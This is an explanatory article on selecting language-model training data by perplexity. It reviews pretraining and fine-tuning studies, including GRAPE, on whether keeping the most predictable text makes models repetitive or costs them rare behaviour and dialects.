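# Does training on low-perplexity data make language models repetitive and cost them rare behaviour?

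## What perplexity measures and why selecting on it might narrow a model

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text. The model assigns probabilities to text one small unit at a time, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers have long compared models by their perplexity on text held back from training. Developers now also use perplexity to select training data. They score a large collection of text with an existing model, keep part of it according to the scores, and train another model on that part. Some of these methods keep the text with the lowest perplexity, which the existing model already predicts well.

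Discarding high-perplexity text saves computing time and removes a lot of junk, but it may also remove useful material. If unusual styles, rare subjects and odd requests appear mostly in this less predictable text, a model trained without it could give stock answers and handle uncommon situations badly. The loss might not show up in benchmarks built from common questions. Whether the model narrows in this way depends on what perplexity measures and what the developer uses it to select.

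### From probabilities to one number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. To score a text, one runs the model over it and notes the probability of each token that actually came next. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the company behind a widely used library of model code, defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

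PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so improbable tokens add large amounts to the average. The exponential then undoes the logarithm. Perplexity is 1 if the model assigned every token a probability of 1, while a perplexity of 50 means that its uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to an even choice among 50 options.

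If a model gives each token in a four-token text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2. If the probabilities are instead 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 3.4, even though the model predicts three of the four tokens well. The last token accounts for about 94% of the sum of negative log probabilities used to calculate perplexity. Researchers call a token "surprising" when the model gives it a low probability.

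One surprising token raises the perplexity of a short text much more than that of a long one. If the same token with probability 0.01 appears among 99 others at 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.16, compared with 1.11 without it. So a filter may reject a short answer because of one odd word but pass a long document that contains many.

The score also depends on how it is computed. Hugging Face notes that the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects its perplexity, as does the amount of preceding text the model can use. One version of GPT-2, an older model, had a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard set of Wikipedia text split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. With overlapping blocks, which gave most tokens more context before them, the same model had a perplexity of 16.44 on the same text. A cutoff chosen for one setup therefore means little in another, and many selection methods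 rank texts against each other under a single setup instead of using a fixed cutoff.

### The model that scores and the model that learns

Selection involves two roles. The *scoring model* supplies the probabilities from which the developer computes perplexity. The *target model* then trains on the selected data. *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic comparison of ways to thin out training text, calls them "reference models" and "pruned models".

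The scoring model and the target model can differ greatly in size. Scoring a web-sized collection takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to use a small scoring model. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, report 216 GPU-hours for perplexity filtering of a fairly small corpus of 6 billion tokens. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, studied whether small models can choose data for larger ones. *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) used a scoring model of 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for target models of 125 and 345 million. Marion and colleagues also used scoring models larger than their targets, with up to 52 billion parameters for target models of 124 million and 1.5 billion.

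A text's perplexity therefore always depends on the scoring model. A model trained on Wikipedia will assign high perplexity to chat messages and forum slang, even if they are common in the collection. The concern about narrowing is most direct when the scoring model and the target model are the same or start from the same weights, because selection then favours text the target model was already likely to write.

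Perplexity filters differ in which part of the ranking they keep. *Low-perplexity selection* keeps the examples, answers or tokens that a scoring model finds least surprising. Marion and colleagues trained separate models on the lowest, middle and highest parts of the ranking. When they kept the middle 30%, they used the examples between the 35th and 65th percentiles. *Suri* (2024), a dataset for training models to write long texts, drew its web pages from those with a perplexity between 35 and 350 under a model trained on Wikipedia. *PPL-Factory* (2026) treats perplexity as a measure of difficulty that depends on the model, and describes examples in the middle band as offering more to learn from while still being learnable. Good results from a filter that keeps the middle band are not evidence that keeping only the most predictable text is safe.

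### Documents, prompts, answers and tokens

Discussions of "perplexity selection" often run together four different choices.

Developers choose which documents to keep for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict bulk text from the web, books and code. They score each document or block of text and drop some.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a pretrained model further on example prompts paired with answers. Its common form is instruction tuning, which *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes as training a model to predict target responses given instructions. A developer with too many prompts can score the prompts themselves to decide which to keep. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) uses a similar method to choose which unlabelled inputs people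 should label. It scores every input with a simple model that predicts each token from the four before it, then passes on the inputs with the lowest perplexity. It sets the high scorers aside as surprising and possibly noisy, though a further quality check can bring some of them back.

*Which answer to keep for a fixed prompt.* Suppose a developer has five candidate answers to one question and wants a single one for training. The relevant quantity is now the perplexity of the answer given the prompt: the formula is the same, but the prompt counts as preceding text and the average runs over the answer's tokens only. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, write out this version together with a ratio built on it, instruction-following difficulty:

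IFD = PPL(answer given the prompt) / PPL(answer alone)

If an answer has a perplexity of 12 alone and 6 after the prompt, the ratio is 0.5, and the prompt has made the answer much easier to predict. A *templated response*, whose wording or structure hardly changes with the prompt, would have a ratio near 1 even if its perplexity is low, because the prompt does little to help predict it. So the two scores can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Han and Huang also describe Superfiltering, an existing method that uses a small model's scores to remove simple examples from fine-tuning data, the reverse of low-perplexity selection.

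A developer can choose which tokens a model learns from by keeping every example whole and having the training program ignore some tokens when it computes the error. This technique is routine. Hugging Face's sample code for measuring perplexity, for example, marks context-only tokens with a special value that excludes them from the average. In training, the same technique lets a model use a surprising token as context without learning to produce it.

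Only document selection and prompt selection can remove a whole subject from the data. If a web filter discards every page about a rare disease, the target model gets no training text about it. *Suri* used a filter unrelated to perplexity that removed every page containing a curly bracket, because the character is common in program code and absent from ordinary prose. That filter must have removed much of the web's writing about programming. Choosing among answers keeps one answer for every prompt, so a question about the disease stays in the training set, though the way the answer treats the disease may change. Skipping tokens also keeps the question, but if the disease's name is among the skipped tokens, the model gets less practice at writing it.

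### The argument for narrowing

Suppose a pool of acceptable answers contains three styles: a common one that makes up 70% of the pool, a less common one that makes up 25% and a rare one that makes up 5%. Suppose also that perplexity rises strictly with rarity, so every answer in the common style has lower perplexity than any answer in the other two. A developer who keeps the 70% of answers with the lowest perplexity then keeps only the common style.

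Entropy measures this loss of variety. For styles with shares p, the entropy in bits is −Σ p × log₂ p, which is zero when there is only one style and grows as the shares become more even. Selection reduces the entropy from about 1.08 bits in the full pool to zero. The table also includes three other ways of keeping 70% of the same pool.

| What the developer keeps | Common | Less common | Rare | Entropy |
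|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.08 bits |
| Lowest 70% by perplexity | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Middle 70% | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0.75 bits |
| Highest 70% | 57% | 36% | 7% | 1.26 bits |
| Lowest 70%, if perplexity follows rarity only loosely | 80% | 17% | 3% | 0.84 bits |

The middle rule preserves a good part of the entropy but deletes the rare style completely, because all of that style falls in the top 15% of the ranking, which the rule removes. An average such as entropy can therefore stay fairly high even when a rare style has disappeared. The last row shows a hypothetical filter that keeps 80% of the common answers, 48% of the less common and 40% of the rare. All three styles survive, but the rare one falls from one answer in 20 to about one in 35.

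Ordinary training adjusts the target model to lower the average negative log-probability of its training text. That average is lowest when the model gives each kind of answer a probability that matches its frequency in the text, so narrow data can produce a narrow model. A model trained from scratch on a single style has no examples of other styles to learn from. Pretraining has already exposed a fine-tuned model to many styles, so fine-tuning on a narrow set makes the others less likely without necessarily erasing them. Repeated rounds, in which each new model's output becomes the next pool, could gradually remove those other styles.

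Seo and colleagues offer some indirect support for the premise that perplexity scores rise with rarity. Instead of perplexity, their filter uses the average frequency of a document's tokens in the corpus, which takes much less compute, and removes documents far from the median. When they mixed Chinese text into an English corpus at 1% of its size, the filter put nearly all of the Chinese documents among the outliers, but it began to accept them as their share grew. The Chinese text was rejected at 1% because it was rare, not because it was worse. This result is about token frequency, however, and the two scores often disagree. When each marked the most extreme 10% of documents, they agreed on just under half.

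### Where the argument can fail

Rare text has high perplexity, but so do misspellings, broken formatting, wrongly encoded text and nonsense, because models assign them low probabilities too. Seo and colleagues examined documents with extreme perplexity that their filter had let through, and found that many looked like well-formed prose at first glance but were meaningless. If the rare 5% of a pool consists of mistakes, removing it both narrows and improves the data.

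Low-perplexity text isn't always good ordinary writing either. Seo and colleagues cite earlier findings that perplexity filters often accept repetitive or patterned noise as valid text. Crawler tarpits, for example, are websites that feed endless machine-generated nonsense to the programs that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) measured pages from one such tool, Nepenthes. With the HTML tags left in, 68.1% of the pages whose nonsense came from a generator trained on books passed a perplexity filter, because tags are highly predictable and lower the average. With the tags removed, 1.2% passed. Real data pipelines strip the tags before they filter, so the higher figure shows a weakness of the score more than a vulnerability in those pipelines. Still, the most predictable 70% of a real collection may be a mixture of standard prose and boilerplate, which is narrower in some ways,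 and worse in others, than the "common answers" in the invented pool above.

A text on a rare subject can still have low perplexity if its prose is predictable. For example, if a model reads a 100-token answer about an obscure metabolic disorder, written in textbook sentences, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of 95 tokens and 0.01 to each of the five technical terms, the perplexity is about 2.0. A quirky answer to an everyday question, with every token at 0.3, has a perplexity of 3.3. Low-perplexity selection would keep the first answer and drop the second. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so style affects it throughout a text, while subject affects it mainly through unusual words.

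Stock phrases can also have high perplexity. A sentence that every commercial chatbot uses may be scarce in the web text a pretrained model learned from, and there is evidence from safety training that a pretrained model assigns low probability to stock refusals. Low-perplexity selection would remove templates if such a model did the scoring, but keep them if the scoring model had already gone through chat training. The argument for narrowing therefore holds only if the scoring model assigns high probability to common answers, the unusual part of the pool is worth keeping, and the selection rule removes high-perplexity data.

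### Measuring diversity

Experiments on narrowing mostly report one of three statistics about a model's outputs.

*Self-BLEU* measures how much a model's outputs overlap in wording. BLEU is a machine translation score based on how many short word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts. To compute self-BLEU, researchers score each output in a set with the others as references, then average the results. A higher score means less diverse outputs, and a set of identical outputs scores 1.

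*Distinct n-grams* measures the same thing by counting sequences of n words, called n-grams. The score is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. Three answers reading "try a short walk", "try a short nap" and "try a short walk" contain nine two-word sequences, of which four are different, so the score is 0.44. Longer outputs score lower simply because they repeat common words more, so the measure is unreliable for comparing models whose answers differ in length.

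*Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over positions, so measuring it doesn't require comparing sampled outputs. A model split evenly between two continuations has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives 99% to the first and 1% to the second has about 0.08 bits. *Suri* applies the same formula to the word counts of a single web page, which gives a rough sign of how varied the page is rather than how varied a model's predictions are.

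All three measure wording, so they can't show whether two answers that share almost no phrases give the same advice, or whether a one-word difference between two near-identical answers is important.

Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. *Within-prompt diversity* is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ from each other, and *across-prompt diversity* is how much answers to different prompts differ. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question, but fits that answer closely to the question, has no within-prompt diversity and high across-prompt diversity. A model that loosely paraphrases the same generic advice whatever the question would look varied within each prompt but repetitive across prompts. An experiment that only compares answers to the same prompt can therefore miss templated responses, which an across-prompt measure would show.

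Researchers can also measure the variety of the training data before training. Wang and colleagues represent each example as a list of numbers and measure the volume the examples span together. Their log determinant distance is the gap between that volume and the volume spanned by an artificial dataset of maximal diversity, divided by the number of examples. A smaller distance means a more diverse dataset. In their experiments, the distance correlated with how well the fine-tuned models followed instructions.

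None of these figures measures how well a model handles the *long tail*, the many kinds of prompt or answer that are each rare in the data. Suppose a test set of 1,000 prompts includes five from people in some unusual danger, and the model answers all five with the same useless paragraph. The average across-prompt diversity will hardly change, and it will not change at all if the test set includes no such prompts. High diversity does not show that a model handles rare situations well either, since varied answers can all be wrong, and in an emergency the right behaviour may be to give nearly the same instructions every time. To find out whether a model can no longer handle a rare situation, someone has to write prompts for that situation, decide beforehand what a good answer must contain, and count how often the model gives one.

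## Pruning pretraining text by perplexity

Developers were ranking web text by perplexity at least four years before Marion and colleagues compared models trained on different parts of the ranking. Early scoring models were often trained on Wikipedia, so a low perplexity meant that a page read like an encyclopedia. Later experiments mostly used scoring models trained on the same kind of text they scored. Keeping only the text with the lowest perplexity has given poor results.

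### Ranking web pages by likeness to Wikipedia

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline that turned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into training text in 174 languages. The pipeline deletes duplicate paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text, identifies each page's language and then scores the page by perplexity. The scores come from 5-gram models, which predict each token from the four before it. Wenzek and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages and split each language's pages into three equal parts, from the "head", with the lowest perplexity, to the "tail", with the highest.

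They found perplexity a fairly good stand-in for quality. Journalism and other well-written text fell in the head, while pages stuffed with keywords had high perplexity. They also trained word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) on each part and tested them on analogy questions. In English, the embeddings scored 77.9 for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. In Polish, the gap between head and tail was smaller, at 65.3 against 59.9.

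The tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums with their own jargon. Some of this text could be useful for particular applications, so Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete anything by score. Analogy questions wouldn't have shown the harm from such a deletion, since they test general vocabulary and grammar.

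Other developers did delete high-perplexity text. *CCMatrix* (2019), a project that mined translated sentence pairs from this data, says the last step of the pipeline keeps only documents with low perplexity. Marion and colleagues cite two later projects that dropped high-perplexity text as unnatural language, again with Wikipedia as the standard.

### Comparing the low, middle and high parts

Marion and colleagues started with 7.6 billion tokens from a 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl. Rule-based filters had already removed repetitive pages, toxic text and pages full of special characters, so some of the obvious junk was gone before they scored the text by perplexity. They cut the text into sequences of 2,048 tokens, scored each one, and kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the data from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. They trained a target model from scratch for each combination.

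Most of the target models had 124 million parameters and trained on 33 billion tokens in total, regardless of how much data was left after pruning. A model given 10% of the data therefore trained on it more than 40 times. This much repetition may hurt a model, but it affected all three parts of the ranking alike, so comparisons between parts of the same size are still fair.

The scoring models had 124 million, 6 billion, 13 billion or 52 billion parameters. Target models trained on the lowest-perplexity part of the data performed worst, and they did even worse when the scoring model was larger. Target models trained on the middle part improved with a larger scoring model. With the 52-billion-parameter scoring model, the best of them had a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best result obtained with a 124-million-parameter one. Marion and colleagues conclude that larger models rank text more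 usefully. If so, a better ranking separates out the easiest text more accurately, which makes the lowest-perplexity part less useful for training.

The gains over no pruning were small. Keeping the middle 50% improved test perplexity by 0.97%, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. The improvement was 1.5% for a target model of 1.5 billion parameters. A scoring model trained on Wikipedia did slightly better than an equally small one trained on Common Crawl, but its best result came from keeping the middle 70% rather than the pages most like Wikipedia.

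Marion and colleagues judged the low-perplexity part only by the trained model's perplexity on held-out text from the same snapshot. A model trained only on the most predictable text should be expected to predict the rest poorly, whatever else it can do. The researchers also fine-tuned some models on six classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, but for perplexity pruning they report results only for models trained on the middle part.

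*Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* tests a method that drops the most predictable text first. The models were trained on a sample of C4, a filtered web corpus, and tested on two other corpora. Dropping 40% of the data by perplexity alone improved the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model trained on the rest from 90.23 to 84.19 on the One Billion Words corpus, while dropping 40% at random worsened it to 93.73. On a corpus of Wikipedia articles, perplexity pruning helped only slightly, and the benefit was gone once 30% of the data had been dropped.

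The same experiment included a rule that added the average rarity of a text's words to its score. Of two equally predictable texts, it keeps the one with rarer words. With 40% of the data dropped, this rule gave a perplexity of 51.44 on the Wikipedia articles, compared with 55.06 for pruning by perplexity alone and 52.23 for no pruning. The argument for the rule is that technical and medical terms can extend a model's knowledge. The result fits that argument, but perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, not whether it knows rare facts.

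### A small model choosing text for larger ones

Ankner and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, tested target models on question-answering tasks as well. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two parts.
2. Train a scoring model of 125 million parameters from scratch on one part, for 26 billion tokens.
3. Compute the perplexity of every sample in the other part.
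4. Keep a fixed share of those samples, usually half: the lowest half, the highest half, or the half between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
5. Train the target model from scratch on the samples that remain.

The pruning experiments used two datasets, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 domains, from legal text to program code, and only 15.61% of it comes from general web scrapes. Dolma has seven domains, and 81.31% of it comes from Common Crawl. The target models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In the main experiments, enough text remained after pruning that no model had to repeat data.

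The evaluation used 33 tasks in five categories. Ankner and colleagues corrected each task's accuracy for guessing:

normalised accuracy = (model's accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

On a question with four choices, a model that is right 40% of the time scores (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 on the scale used below. A model that guesses at random scores zero on average. Each category's score is the average of its tasks, and the overall score is the average of the five categories.

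To find the best rule they trained 1-billion-parameter models on each half of the ranking:

| Text kept | Average score, the Pile | Average score, Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Selecting low-perplexity text gave the worst results on both datasets, reducing the average score by about 30% on the Pile and about 6% on Dolma. High-perplexity text worked best for the Pile, and medium-perplexity text (the middle half) worked best for Dolma. Keeping the middle half of the Pile did slightly worse than not pruning it, so a rule that works for one dataset may fail on another.

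These scores provide little evidence about whether a model gives stock answers. On the multiple-choice tasks, the evaluation takes the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. The other tasks require an exact short answer or a specific sequence of tokens. A target model could therefore become much more repetitive in open-ended writing without scoring lower on any of these tasks.

### Which domains survive

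Ankner and colleagues compared the make-up of each dataset before and after pruning with the best-performing rule. On the Pile, keeping the higher-perplexity half nearly doubled the shares of two collections of general web pages, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2. The shares of PubMed Central (biomedical papers), ArXiv (scientific papers) and GitHub (code) fell by at least a factor of three. Dolma also shifted towards web text, but less strongly.

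These changes in share show roughly what the low-perplexity half of the Pile contained. The rule kept the high-perplexity half, so a domain whose share fell to a third of its original value had about five sixths of its text in the low half. A domain whose share nearly doubled had almost none there. The models trained on the low half were therefore trained on most of the papers and code but very little of the general web. That probably explains much of the drop in their scores, from 28.11 to 18.66 on language understanding and from 10.31 to 5.76 on common-sense reasoning.

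On the Pile, the specialised domains were more predictable than the others. Code and long papers may have had low perplexity because code repeats its own keywords and variable names, and a long paper gives the scoring model a lot of context. The premise that rare kinds of text have high perplexity therefore fails here for whole domains, though it may hold for unusual documents within them.

*CCI4.0* (2025), a more recent bilingual pretraining dataset, shows a similar ordering. It sorts text into 26 subdomains and compares their average loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Text about games had the highest loss, while text about law, government, science and health had some of the lowest. A single strict cutoff for the whole dataset would therefore have removed a larger share of the games text than of any other subject. *CCI4.0* instead removes only the 0.5% of samples with the highest loss in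 each domain, which deletes outliers and leaves the balance of subjects nearly unchanged.

Some developers now drop examples from both ends of the perplexity ranking. *SynthCoder* (2025), which trains code-completion models after pretraining, removes the lowest and highest 5% of its examples. It removes the lowest because the model has probably learned them already.

Selecting low-perplexity text still hurts performance when the balance of sources is kept fixed. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected from a pool of 447 billion. Every selection method had to preserve the original proportions of the sources, so none could replace web pages with scientific papers. The models trained on the lowest-perplexity text averaged 41.7 on ten tasks, against 43.5 for the highest-perplexity text and 44.9 for a random selection.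 Low-perplexity selection hurt common-sense reasoning most, lowering the score from 55.0 to 49.6.

Peng and colleagues kept only about 7% of the pool, whereas Ankner and colleagues kept half. This stricter selection doesn't seem to explain the result by itself, because another 30-billion-token selection from the same pool, made up of documents that a trained rater had given its top overall quality score, averaged 49.1. Most of the rater's 14 quality criteria had little correlation with perplexity. The low-perplexity text seems to have lacked something useful within each source, perhaps variety, but Peng and colleagues didn't measure how varied each selection was. They tested only one corpus and one model size, and didn't test text from the middle of the perplexity ranking.

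### A rising average with a loss inside it

Ankner and colleagues then applied the winning rules to 3-billion-parameter models. On the Pile, the pruned model matched the unpruned model's final average in 1.45 times fewer training steps, and on Dolma in 1.14 times fewer. The final scores by category were:

| 3-billion-parameter model | World knowledge | Common sense | Language understanding | Symbolic problem solving | Reading comprehension | Average |
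|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, no pruning | 21.82 | 13.09 | 39.08 | 4.88 | 14.28 | 18.63 |
| The Pile, highest half | 25.80 | 16.24 | 43.32 | 2.91 | 15.07 | 20.67 |
| Dolma, no pruning | 23.56 | 14.29 | 39.57 | 4.40 | 14.20 | 19.20 |
| Dolma, middle half | 24.19 | 16.48 | 41.80 | 3.30 | 13.19 | 19.79 |

The pruned Pile model trained on the highest-perplexity half of its data, and the pruned Dolma model on the middle half. Neither trained on the lowest-perplexity text, so the table is not evidence of how selecting such text affects symbolic problem solving. It does show that the average rose while one of its components fell.

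Pruning the Pile raised the average score across the five task categories from 18.63 to 20.67, but symbolic problem solving fell from 4.88 to 2.91, a loss of 40%. On Dolma, the average rose from 19.20 to 19.79, while symbolic problem solving fell from 4.40 to 3.30 and reading comprehension also fell. Each category counts for a fifth of the average, so a two-point drop in one category lowers the average by only 0.4, even when those two points are a large share of that category's score. If the pruned Pile model had scored zero on symbolic problem solving, its average would still have been 20.09, above the unpruned model's 18.63.

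The symbolic tasks include arithmetic, algorithms and logical deduction. The missing code and scientific papers may explain the Pile model's loss, but Ankner and colleagues leave that question for future work. Small changes could also be noise, because scores of 3 to 5 are barely better than guessing and each experiment had only two trials. The 1-billion-parameter models lost much less, 0.17 points on the Pile and 0.14 on Dolma. When Ankner and colleagues kept only the top 25% of the Pile instead of the top 50%, the small model's symbolic score was 3.73, higher than the 3.53 it reached with no pruning.

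The larger models' losses are bigger than that scatter and appear on both datasets, so a real effect is plausible. The evidence would be more convincing if a category with higher scores had shown the same pattern.

Training the small models on five times as many tokens reduced their average gain from pruning on Dolma from 1.51 points to 0.84, but barely changed the gain on the Pile, which went from 1.89 to 1.74. Pruning also stopped helping when data was so scarce that training without pruning would already have required more than two passes through it. Developers with limited text in a language or field therefore have less reason to prune it.

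### Why test-set perplexity misled

Ankner and colleagues found that a target model's perplexity on held-out text from the original dataset could worsen while its task scores improved. For the small models on the Pile, test-set perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 while the average task score rose from 13.73 to 15.62. On Dolma, perplexity rose from 13.53 to 14.33 and the average task score from 13.84 to 15.35.

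The cause is a mismatch between training and test text. The held-out set keeps the original proportions of papers, code and web pages, but pruning changes them in the training set. A model that learns the new proportions assigns lower probabilities to the kinds of text that pruning made scarce, and each token of that text in the held-out set worsens its score.

A modest decline in one domain would be enough to raise perplexity as much as it rose on the Pile. Suppose that code makes up 10% of the test tokens, and that the model trained on pruned data has an average negative log-probability 0.83 higher on code and unchanged elsewhere. The overall average then rises by 0.083, which raises perplexity by about 8.7%, from 7.83 to 8.51. The model could still be better at every question that doesn't involve code.

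This casts doubt on the method Marion and colleagues used to reject the low-perplexity part of the ranking, but probably not on their conclusion, since low-perplexity selection also did worse on the tasks used by Ankner and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the lowest-perplexity text had a higher test perplexity than the one trained on randomly selected text (16.04 against 10.75) and a lower task average.

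The rise in test-set perplexity is still worth attention for rare material, because it means that the pruned model has become worse at predicting some part of the original text. The task average doesn't show which part, but reporting perplexity separately for each domain or dialect would.

### Dialects and other unusual writing

The spoken-style comments in CCNet's tail suggest that quality filters could remove dialects. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. A classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, it labelled 0.0009%, about 200 times less.

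They also ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language. The filters included classifiers, n-gram perplexity models and language models that rate text directly, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, the opposite of what one might expect from CCNet.

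Some of the rejected text may not have been dialect. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check documents from C4 that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. Among documents labelled with at least 90% confidence, the speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the labelled documents were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter ought to reject. The comparison of filters used the same classifier, with a threshold of 80%.

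Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on text from known sources, and 11 of the 16 favoured transcripts of natural conversation over tweets and song lyrics. Because such transcripts are scarce online, the researchers suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. They trained no models on the filtered text, so their study doesn't show how much a dialect's absence from the training data harms a model's users.

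Developers may not need to filter so heavily. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on raw web text with models trained on filtered versions of it, including DCLM-Baseline, a widely used dataset that keeps 2.1% of the original pool. It found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. The filters were rules and classifiers, so the result applies to perplexity filtering only by analogy. If it also holds for perplexity, a developer could keep the blog comments and specialist forums with little loss of quality, though training would take more computing time.

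## Choosing the answer a model already finds most likely

In pretraining, keeping only the lowest-perplexity documents made models worse. Low-perplexity selection is more likely to work in fine-tuning, because the target model has already learned from a wide range of text. The developer can also keep every prompt and use perplexity only to choose among several answers to it. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduced one such method, GRAPE. In the paper's two main experiments, GRAPE had a higher average benchmark score than every alternative.

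### How GRAPE picks an answer

The method has four steps:

1. Collect several answers to each instruction, either from existing datasets that share instructions or by sampling new answers from several models.
2. Run the target model, before any fine-tuning, over each answer with the instruction in front of it, and compute the answer's probability.
3. Keep the answer or answers with the highest probability for each instruction.
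4. Fine-tune the target model on them in the usual way.

The scoring model and the target model are therefore the same. Zhang and colleagues specify a length-normalised probability on their project page. In its usual form this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity, so the answer with the highest score has the lowest perplexity. Normalisation can change which answer scores highest. A 10-token answer with every token at 0.5 has a total probability of about 0.001, while a 100-token answer with every token at 0.9 has a total of about 0.00003. After normalisation the short answer scores 0.5 and the long one 0.9, which reverses their ranking.

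The argument for GRAPE is that a pretrained model has broad abilities, and that a small fine-tuning set written in an unfamiliar way can damage them. Answers close to what the model would already write should change it less. Zhang and colleagues checked this directly by measuring the distance between the model's parameters before and after training. For Mistral-7B, the distance was 8.006 after training on the highest-probability answers and 8.029 after training on the lowest. The differences for two other models were also below 0.5%, so these results give the argument little support.

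### The reasoning experiment

The first test used UltraInteract, a dataset of about 80,800 coding, maths and logic problems with more than 280,000 worked answers. Zhang and colleagues used six models to generate roughly ten times as many new answers, then filtered out invalid ones based on their final results. From this pool, GRAPE selected as many answers per problem as the original dataset had, about 3.5 on average.

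They compared it with the original answers, answers from Llama 3.1 405B (the strongest model in the pool), and a random set three times as large. The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks and three maths benchmarks. Each maths benchmark is counted twice, once for solutions in words and once for solutions written as programs.

| Target model | Original answers | Llama 405B answers | Three times the data | GRAPE |
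|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The strongest teacher model did not give the best results, and adding more correct answers often lowered scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the larger set lowered the average by 5.1 points. Over 40% of that loss came from one score, for solving maths problems by writing a program, which fell from 31.0 to 11.2. A random mixture of answer formats may have made the model's choice of format less reliable. If so, part of GRAPE's advantage comes from training on answers with a more consistent format.

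The large gain for Qwen2.5-7B over the original answers may be overstated. Two of the nine scores behind its 45.1 are identical to those of the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error.

A smaller experiment with Mistral-7B kept one answer per problem. The model averaged 29.8 when trained on the most probable answer in the original dataset, and 27.1 when trained on a random answer from the enlarged pool. Both scores were below the 32.7 it averaged when trained on the full original dataset. Keeping several answers per problem therefore seems to help, although the full dataset also gave the model about 3.5 times as much training.

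### The test on Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 data

Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 are open projects that publish the data they use to turn pretrained models into assistants. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues combined the two projects' fine-tuning answers with the answers marked as better in their preference data. They kept every instruction that had at least two different answers, which left 350,400 instructions and about 1.03 million answers, and applied no further filter.

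The averages below cover coding, maths, general knowledge, reasoning and two scores from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers against a reference model's.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-probability answer | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Original fine-tuning answer | 350,400 | 30.5 | 24.9 | 43.4 |
| Random answer | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
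| S2L selection | 350,400 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| Full Tulu 3 fine-tuning set | 939,000 | 32.4 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| All answers to the shared instructions | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Everything available | 1.58 million | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |
| GRAPE | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |

The original table labels the first row "Highest", presumably meaning the highest perplexity, since the text lists the lowest-probability answer as a baseline and no other row fits it. All three models score higher when trained on random answers than on the lowest-probability ones, and higher still when trained on the highest-probability ones. This is the best evidence that probability itself helps in choosing which answers to train on.

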